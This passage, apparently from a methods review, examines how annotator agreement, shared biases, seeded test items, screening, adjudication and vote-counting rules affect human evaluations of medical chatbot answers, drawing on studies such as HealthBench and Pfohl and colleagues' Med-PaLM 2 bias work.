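Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated that the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. The unexplained part includes real differences between good and bad replies that physicians agreed on, because the statistical model had no separate term for the reply. A kappa of just under 0.4 means that two physicians' labels for the same case share a little under 40% of their variance. Subtracting the criterion's 15.8% leaves slightly more than 20% for agreement about particular replies. By this rough calculation, about 60% of the variance is disagreement that neither the criterion nor a physician's general strictness explains.

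Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, but the paper cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who had diagnosed atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis on a second reading only 53% of the time.

The 2.4% figure means that the physicians hardly differed in how strict they were overall. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a team with similar labels would gain little by excluding unusually strict or lenient doctors. But the figure doesn't show that the physicians were free of bias, because a belief that all 186 of them held would not raise it.

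Physicians labelling HealthBench disagreed on 28.0% of cases from conversations that left out information or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and on 13.2% when there was none, so the labels don't suggest that medical uncertainty causes much disagreement. Bias audits often leave out a user's age or sex on purpose, so their annotators may disagree more than those in other studies. Still, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement in HealthBench.

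Clinicians can also differ when a written rule largely settles the answer. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Santos, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of heart risk under European guidelines. Their weighted kappa against three senior cardiologists was 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.67). The cardiologists had at first disagreed on three of the 30 patients. The guidelines' formula applied to 20 patients. When the researchers ran it on details that language models had extracted from the notes, agreement with the cardiologists rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. For those patients, at least, the notes contained enough information for a fairly consistent answer.

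### Sentences and whole answers

Agreement also depends on how much text each label covers. Bologna and colleagues had physicians label whole answers and up to six separate sentences from each. The table gives Randolph's kappa for three judgments. For the last column, the team combined the sentence labels into one label for the whole answer, which counted as incorrect if any sentence was labeled incorrect.

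| Judgment | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence labels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The team's explanation is that physicians can check a single claim by itself but need the rest of the answer to judge relevance. Missing warnings are hard to judge with either method because no particular sentence contains the fault. Labelling by sentence also took almost twice as long per answer (460 seconds against 239), though labelling three sentences instead of six gave similar ratings.

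The improvement for correctness may be less impressive than it looks. With three possible labels, a Randolph's kappa of 0.90 corresponds to 93% agreement. Two physicians who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct would score the same without agreeing on which sentences were wrong. Alpha or Cohen's kappa would be close to zero in that case, but Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because they considered it a better measure of agreement among experts.

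### One question split into ten

Levy and colleagues computed kappa for their age labels by treating each of the ten ages as a separate yes-or-no item, which causes several problems.

The researchers' overall agreement of 88% on GPT-3.5's answers hides lower agreement about the youngest and oldest ages. Half of the 1,060 boxes were for ages 18 to 40, which the chatbot served best. Both researchers ticked 512 of those 530 boxes, so they disagreed on at most 18. The kappa implies roughly 125 disagreements in total, so at least 107 of them must have been among the 530 boxes for ages 10, 15, 50, 60 and 70. Agreement was therefore at least 97% for ages 18 to 40 and at most 80% for the other ages, on which the audit's finding about age depends.

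The boxes are also not independent. A researcher who takes a lenient view of an answer will probably tick 50, 60 and 70, so one difference of opinion with a stricter colleague can produce three disagreements. If the ten boxes for an answer had an average correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent boxes, and all 1,060 would carry about as much as 190. A margin of error that treated all 1,060 as independent would be far too narrow. Resampling whole answers rather than individual boxes avoids this.

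Pooling labels across ages can produce a positive kappa even when the labels for each age match only by chance. Suppose two annotators each tick a random 95% of the boxes for age 25 and a random 50% of those for age 70. At each age separately, their kappa is 0. When the ages are pooled, they agree on 70% of the boxes, chance agreement is 60%, and kappa is 0.25. The pooled kappa is positive because both tick 25 more often than 70, although they agree no more than chance would predict on which answers fail older people. If they tick 70 less often because they both assume the topic doesn't concern older people, that shared assumption raises their kappa.

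Reporting agreement separately for each age solves most of this. A team could also ask graders for the youngest and oldest ages an answer suits, and use a version of alpha that counts the gap between ages 40 and 50 as a smaller disagreement than the gap between 40 and 70.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement statistics measure whether annotators give the same labels, not whether those labels are correct. Suppose two annotators review 100 answers that are all correct for a woman of 45, and 40 of the answers are about pregnancy. Both annotators think pregnancy is irrelevant after 40, so they tick the box for her age on only the other 60. They agree on every answer and their kappa is 1, but both are wrong about the 40 pregnancy answers.

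A third annotator who doesn't share the belief ticks the box for all 100 answers and is right every time. She agrees with each of the others on 60 answers, the number expected by chance when one annotator always gives the same label, so her kappa with each of them is 0. A team that removes annotators who disagree with the rest would remove the only one without the bias.

Disagreement between annotators puts a lower limit on their error rate. If every item has one right answer and two annotators disagree on 12% of items, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6%. But their agreement on the other 88% doesn't show that the rate is low, because both could be wrong on any number of those items.

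This happened in both of the large studies. Eight of the ten experts who checked Med-PaLM 2's false answer about skin thickness agreed that it was not biased. In MDHJudgments, the clinicians found errors in 692 of the 834 sections they reviewed. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the 834, and even if all the other 445 contained errors, at least 247 of the 389 must have too. The first readers had not disagreed about any of those 247 sections.

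Agreement between language models deserves the same caution. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) compared how three models and 12 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about medical ethics. The models agreed with one another on 76.8% of questions, while the physicians agreed with one another on 55.9%. The paper suggests that this consistency could make the models useful consultants, but they may have learned the same conventional answers from similar text, and they agreed with the physicians only 57.9% of the time. The physicians' disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, because some ethical questions have more than one defensible answer.

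Whom an answer suits can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, annotators may have to decide whether advice about pregnancy applies at age 50. A rule in the instructions will usually raise agreement on such questions, even if it is a bad rule. If a team told its annotators to ignore pregnancy after 40, kappa would probably go up, but the labels would get worse.

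## How can a study test its annotators for the assumption it is studying?

Annotators who share an assumption tend to agree, so a team has to check their labels against answers it knows from another source. No study of medical chatbots seems to have taken all the steps described here, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

### Seeded items for every group

A seeded item is a test answer whose correct label the team already knows, mixed in with the real answers so that annotators can't pick it out. The label should come from outside the team, for example from clinical guidance to continue contraception for at least a year after the last period. Statutes can also supply labels. When Levy and colleagues asked "Can you get an IUD without parent permission?", models replied that minors in the United States don't need permission, although the law differs between states. The team can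 use national birth figures to check a reply that says women over 40 hardly ever have babies.

The seeded items should include similar flaws for every group under study. In an audit of age bias, some annotators could see a reply that fails to mention pregnancy to a 25-year-old asking about a late period, while others see the same reply to a 45-year-old. The team can then calculate a miss rate for each age. It also needs to include sound answers for each age, because an annotator who rejects everything would catch every flaw.

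Five flawed items per group are too few to judge one person. Someone who misses 30% of such flaws has a 17% chance of catching all five (0.7⁵). With ten items, that chance falls to 3%. But a rule that allows no misses also fails many good annotators, so it is better to use more items and allow a few misses.

| Share of flaws the annotator misses | Passes with no misses in 5 | No misses in 10 | At most one miss in 10 | At most two misses in 20 |
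|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 91% | 92% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 15% | 4% |

Twenty items per group separate these two annotators well, but an audit of ten ages would then need 200 flawed items per person, or almost 17 hours of work at five minutes each. A team that only wants the error rates of its whole panel needs far fewer per person. If 20 annotators each label five flawed items per age, the team has 100 labels for every age. The annotators should get different items, or the result will depend too much on five particular answers.

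Seeded items can only test for assumptions the team has thought of, and their labels can be out of date. In 2020, for example, a team that took its labels from standard practice would have failed an annotator for objecting to a race-adjusted kidney formula. Invented flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones, which a pilot can supply. Pfohl and colleagues collected 121 answers that at least one of three physicians had called biased, looked for patterns in them, and wrote new test questions based on those patterns. A team could search its own pilot for flawed answers to use as seeded items, as long as it checks each flaw against an outside source.

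### What to do about annotators who fail

The simplest response is to exclude annotators who hold the assumption. In the earlier example of hidden bias, annotators missed 10% of the flaws in answers for 25-year-olds and 60% in answers for 50-year-olds, which shrank the measured gap between the two ages from 25 points to 7.5. Suppose the 60% is an average over ten annotators, six of whom miss 90% of the flaws in answers for 50-year-olds and four of whom miss 15%. The table shows how different ways of handling these annotators would change the average score.

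| What the team does | Score at 25 | Score at 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 95.5% | 88% | 7.5 points |
| Excludes the six | 95.5% | 74.5% | 21 points |
| Keeps everyone and corrects with the true miss rates | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Keeps everyone and corrects with a miss rate at 50 that is too low (30%) | 95% | 83% | 12 points |

Exclusion works well here because the team knows which six people to remove. In practice, a screen may instead select people who share the researchers' views. For example, a team that decides pregnancy advice is always relevant to a 50-year-old will exclude annotators who know how rare births are at that age and think them too rare to matter. Someone outside the team should therefore check the seeded labels, and the team should drop any item on which informed people could disagree.

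A screen can also make the panel less diverse. Suppose people must flag at least three of five biased answers to pass, and each age group flags them as often as it reported bias in the study by Pfohl and colleagues (68% of ratings by people under 25 and 22% by people 65 and over). About 81% of the youngest group would pass, but only 7% of the oldest. A panel that started with equal numbers of each would end up with about 11 young people for each older one. Adding unbiased answers to the screen would reduce this imbalance if younger people are simply readier to tick "bias" on any answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much such screens reduce diversity in studies of chatbots' health answers.

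Training annotators keeps more of them on the panel. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), 26 medical students rated 2,800 answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. A physician reviewed each student's ratings of the first five answers and explained any misunderstanding of the instructions. The team corrected obvious mistakes but left legitimate differences of opinion alone, and the students then worked independently. This is a sensible compromise, but a physician can learn little about a student from five answers, and one who shares the assumption could pass it on to all 26. Only students who met the study's criteria took part, and the paper doesn't report how many did not meet them.

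Even after calibration, the three students rating an answer gave the same label for whether it answered the question only 40% of the time. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar et al., 2024) recommends retraining annotators and repeating the evaluation until they reach a consensus, such as a kappa of 0.7. Retraining may clear up confusion over vague instructions, but annotators who share a mistake could reach 0.7 without correcting it. It would be better to stop training when annotators do equally well on new seeded items for every group.

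Statistical correction keeps every annotator, but it needs accurate error rates. In the table, using a miss rate of 30% at age 50 instead of the true 60% leaves half the bias hidden. A team could easily make this mistake if its seeded flaws were more obvious than the real ones. Even a five-point error matters, since an estimate of 55% would give a corrected gap of 22 points and an estimate of 65% would give 29.

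Some methods estimate annotators' reliability without any seeded items. Soni and Demner-Fushman used MACE, which, like Dawid and Skene's method, estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. One of their labels, "refutes", meant that an answer contradicted the patient's medical notes. It made up 7.3% of the students' individual labels, but majority vote assigned it to 3.6% of answers and MACE to 14.0%. Nobody adjudicated the answers afterwards, so it isn't clear which figure is closest to the truth. But MACE and a simple sum of the students' scores ranked the study's 28 AI systems in a similar order.

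A team should also publish its results with and without the annotators who failed. In the example above, readers would see gaps of 7.5 and 21 points and know that the finding depends heavily on who did the labelling. If the two gaps were nearly the same, the exclusions would hardly matter.

Whichever response a team chooses, it should keep the screening items separate from the items that produce the result. Levy's study did not, because it used its relevance question to remove workers' labels from the answers it was scoring. Suppose that annotators label answers by flipping coins, and that the team drops everyone who accepts more than half of the answers for older users, on the grounds that they overlook older people's needs. The screening alone will make the remaining labels show bias against older users.

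### Pairs that differ in one detail

Counterfactual pairs can reveal an annotator's assumption more directly than a single answer can. Pfohl and colleagues designed a three-question form for such pairs. Annotators first say whether the ideal answers to the two questions differ ("yes", "no" or "unsure"). They then place the actual answers in one of four categories, from nearly identical to different in content, wording and structure. Finally, they judge whether the pair shows bias.

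The team tried the form on pairs it had written and on 200 more that Med-PaLM 2 had generated. One pair was about reducing breast cancer risk, first for a White woman and then for a Black man. On the team's own pairs, physicians reported bias 12.7% of the time and equity experts 18.3%.

When raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the amount of bias they reported had no clear link to how similar the actual answers were. Agreement on the third question was also very poor, with an alpha of −0.11 among physicians and 0.11 among equity experts. The form therefore seems more useful for finding out what annotators believe than for measuring bias from one person's label.

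To test annotators with it, a team can choose pairs for which outside evidence settles the first question. For example, if a pair about kidney function differs only in the patient's race, an annotator who answers "yes" would reveal a mistaken belief. The form should show the two questions before the chatbot's answers, because an annotator who has just read a confident explanation of racial differences may take her opinion from it.

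A team can also give two groups of annotators the same answer and change only the user's age. Suppose 100 annotators read a sound reply about treating chlamydia for a user of 25, and another 100 read the same reply for a user of 70. If 90 accept it for the younger user and 75 for the older one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody should see both versions, since that would reveal the purpose. This test shows what the panel does on average, but not which annotators hold the belief. It works only if age makes no difference to the right advice.

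### Sources and annotators with different training

Asking annotators for a source makes them check what they think they know, and it lets others see why they chose a label. The evidence that this helps is only suggestive. The first readers who had to find sources for Cecil and Freedman caught more errors than those who didn't, but the groups differed in other ways. Nobody seems to have tested the requirement by assigning it at random.

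Annotators should have to cite a source for favorable labels as well as unfavorable ones. Cecil and Freedman's first readers had to write a comment when they marked a section as inaccurate but not when they passed it, so passing it was less work. In a bias audit, the source should also cover the group in question. An annotator who thinks women can't get pregnant after 40 could easily find a page that supports a reply about late periods, but she would be more likely to notice what the reply leaves out if she had to find a page about women of 45. Looking up sources takes time, though, and an old page may repeat the annotator's mistake.

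Annotators with different training may make different mistakes, but different job titles aren't enough. When Pfohl's physicians and equity experts checked Med-PaLM 2's answers to the nine race-based questions from Omiye's study, no more than three of the five raters in either group called any answer biased, even though several contained known errors. A team should have a specific reason to expect different knowledge. For example, a midwife who often looks after older mothers is unlikely to overlook them. Seeded items can then show whether she catches flaws that the other annotators miss.

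Such mixed panels are still uncommon. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. In 51, all the annotators were clinicians from a single specialty, and only nine studies combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or researchers. At least 47 had five or fewer annotators. The review also warns against using experts for questions outside their expertise, such as asking clinicians whether a layperson would understand an answer.

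### Adjudicating labels that nobody disputed

Adjudicators usually don't see an error that everyone misses, because it causes no dispute. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators saw what GPT-5 had flagged as well as the disputes, but not the roughly 900 sections that GPT-5 and the first readers had all passed. The paper lists the lack of a random sample among its limitations, because without one, nobody knows how well the adjudicators would agree on ordinary sections.

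Checking even a small random sample would have helped. If adjudicators had checked 100 of those 900 sections and found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 3%, or fewer than 30 missed errors in all. If they had found ten, the best estimate would be 90 missed errors, with a plausible range of about 45 to 160, still far fewer than the 692 sections in which the clinicians found errors.

A bias audit needs a sample from each user group. Suppose adjudicators check 100 undisputed "correct" labels for 25-year-old users and 100 for 50-year-old users, and find 2 missed flaws in the younger group and 15 in the older. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the annotators overlook older users' needs. The adjudicators could have missed this if they had checked only disputed answers.

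Adjudicators who know that every answer has been disputed may expect to find errors, so the team should mix in undisputed answers and not tell them which are which. The adjudicators should also have done well on the seeded items for every group.

### Counting the votes

The same labels can give very different results depending on how a team combines them. Three physicians and three equity experts rated nearly every answer in the mixed set that Pfohl and colleagues used. The table shows how often each group reported bias under three rules for combining labels. The first row is an estimate from the published rates and agreement figures.

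| Counting rule | Physicians | Health equity experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | about 20% | 45% to 52% | 25 to 32 points |
| Every rating counts separately | 8% | 22% | 14 points |
| Majority vote | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

The reported rate of bias and the difference between equity experts and physicians were both larger when one vote was enough than under majority vote. But the ratio between the groups was smaller. Equity experts reported bias nearly five times as often as physicians under majority vote, and only about two and a half times as often when one vote was enough. A paper could therefore make the two groups look more or less alike through its choice of voting rule or measure, without changing any labels. On the counterfactual pairs, though, counting any single vote raised the reported rate of bias without consistently widening the difference between the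 groups.

A team should choose its rule for combining annotators' labels before it sees them. If the aim is to find as many faults as possible, one vote should be enough to send an answer to adjudication. Majority vote is a poor choice for rare faults that most annotators overlook. Averaging all the ratings is a reasonable default for estimating how common a fault is, especially if the team also has error rates from seeded items.

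### What a paper should report

Researchers who test health chatbots can follow a checklist called CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool). *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026), which tested answers about vision loss from brain disease, used it to decide what to record in advance, including model versions, test dates, prompts and evaluation procedures. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) includes its completed checklist. But a complete report can still describe a poor evaluation. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), a study of advice about mouth ulcers, explicitly doesn't treat its completed checklist as validation of its methods.

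Reviews have found large gaps in what studies report. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 (29%) reported that their annotators were blinded, 20 (14%) reported that they were not, and 80 (56%) gave no information. Many also left it unclear whether annotators were adequately trained. In the newer review by Yang and colleagues, five of the 71 studies didn't define the qualities they asked people to rate, and three didn't make clear who the annotators were or what they specialized in. Neither review reports how many studies excluded annotators or tested them for the bias under study.

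For a bias audit, a paper should report at least the following:

- **Recruitment:** where the annotators came from, how much they earned, and any ties to the research team or the chatbot's maker.
- **Credentials:** what qualifications they had, and whether anybody checked them.
- **Exclusions:** how many people failed each test, and the results with and without them.
- **Instructions:** the full form, including examples, warnings about rare cases and any changes made after a pilot.
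- **Agreement and error rates:** separate figures for each demographic group and type of item.
- **Individual labels:** every annotator's label for every item, under a code instead of a name, with the rule for combining them.

The individual labels are especially valuable because other researchers can use them to try a different counting rule or leave out an annotator. They can also raise privacy concerns if published with personal details. Pfohl and colleagues published their ratings with the age groups of the members of the public, but not their race or gender, so others can recheck the large difference between younger and older participants but not the one between Black and White participants.
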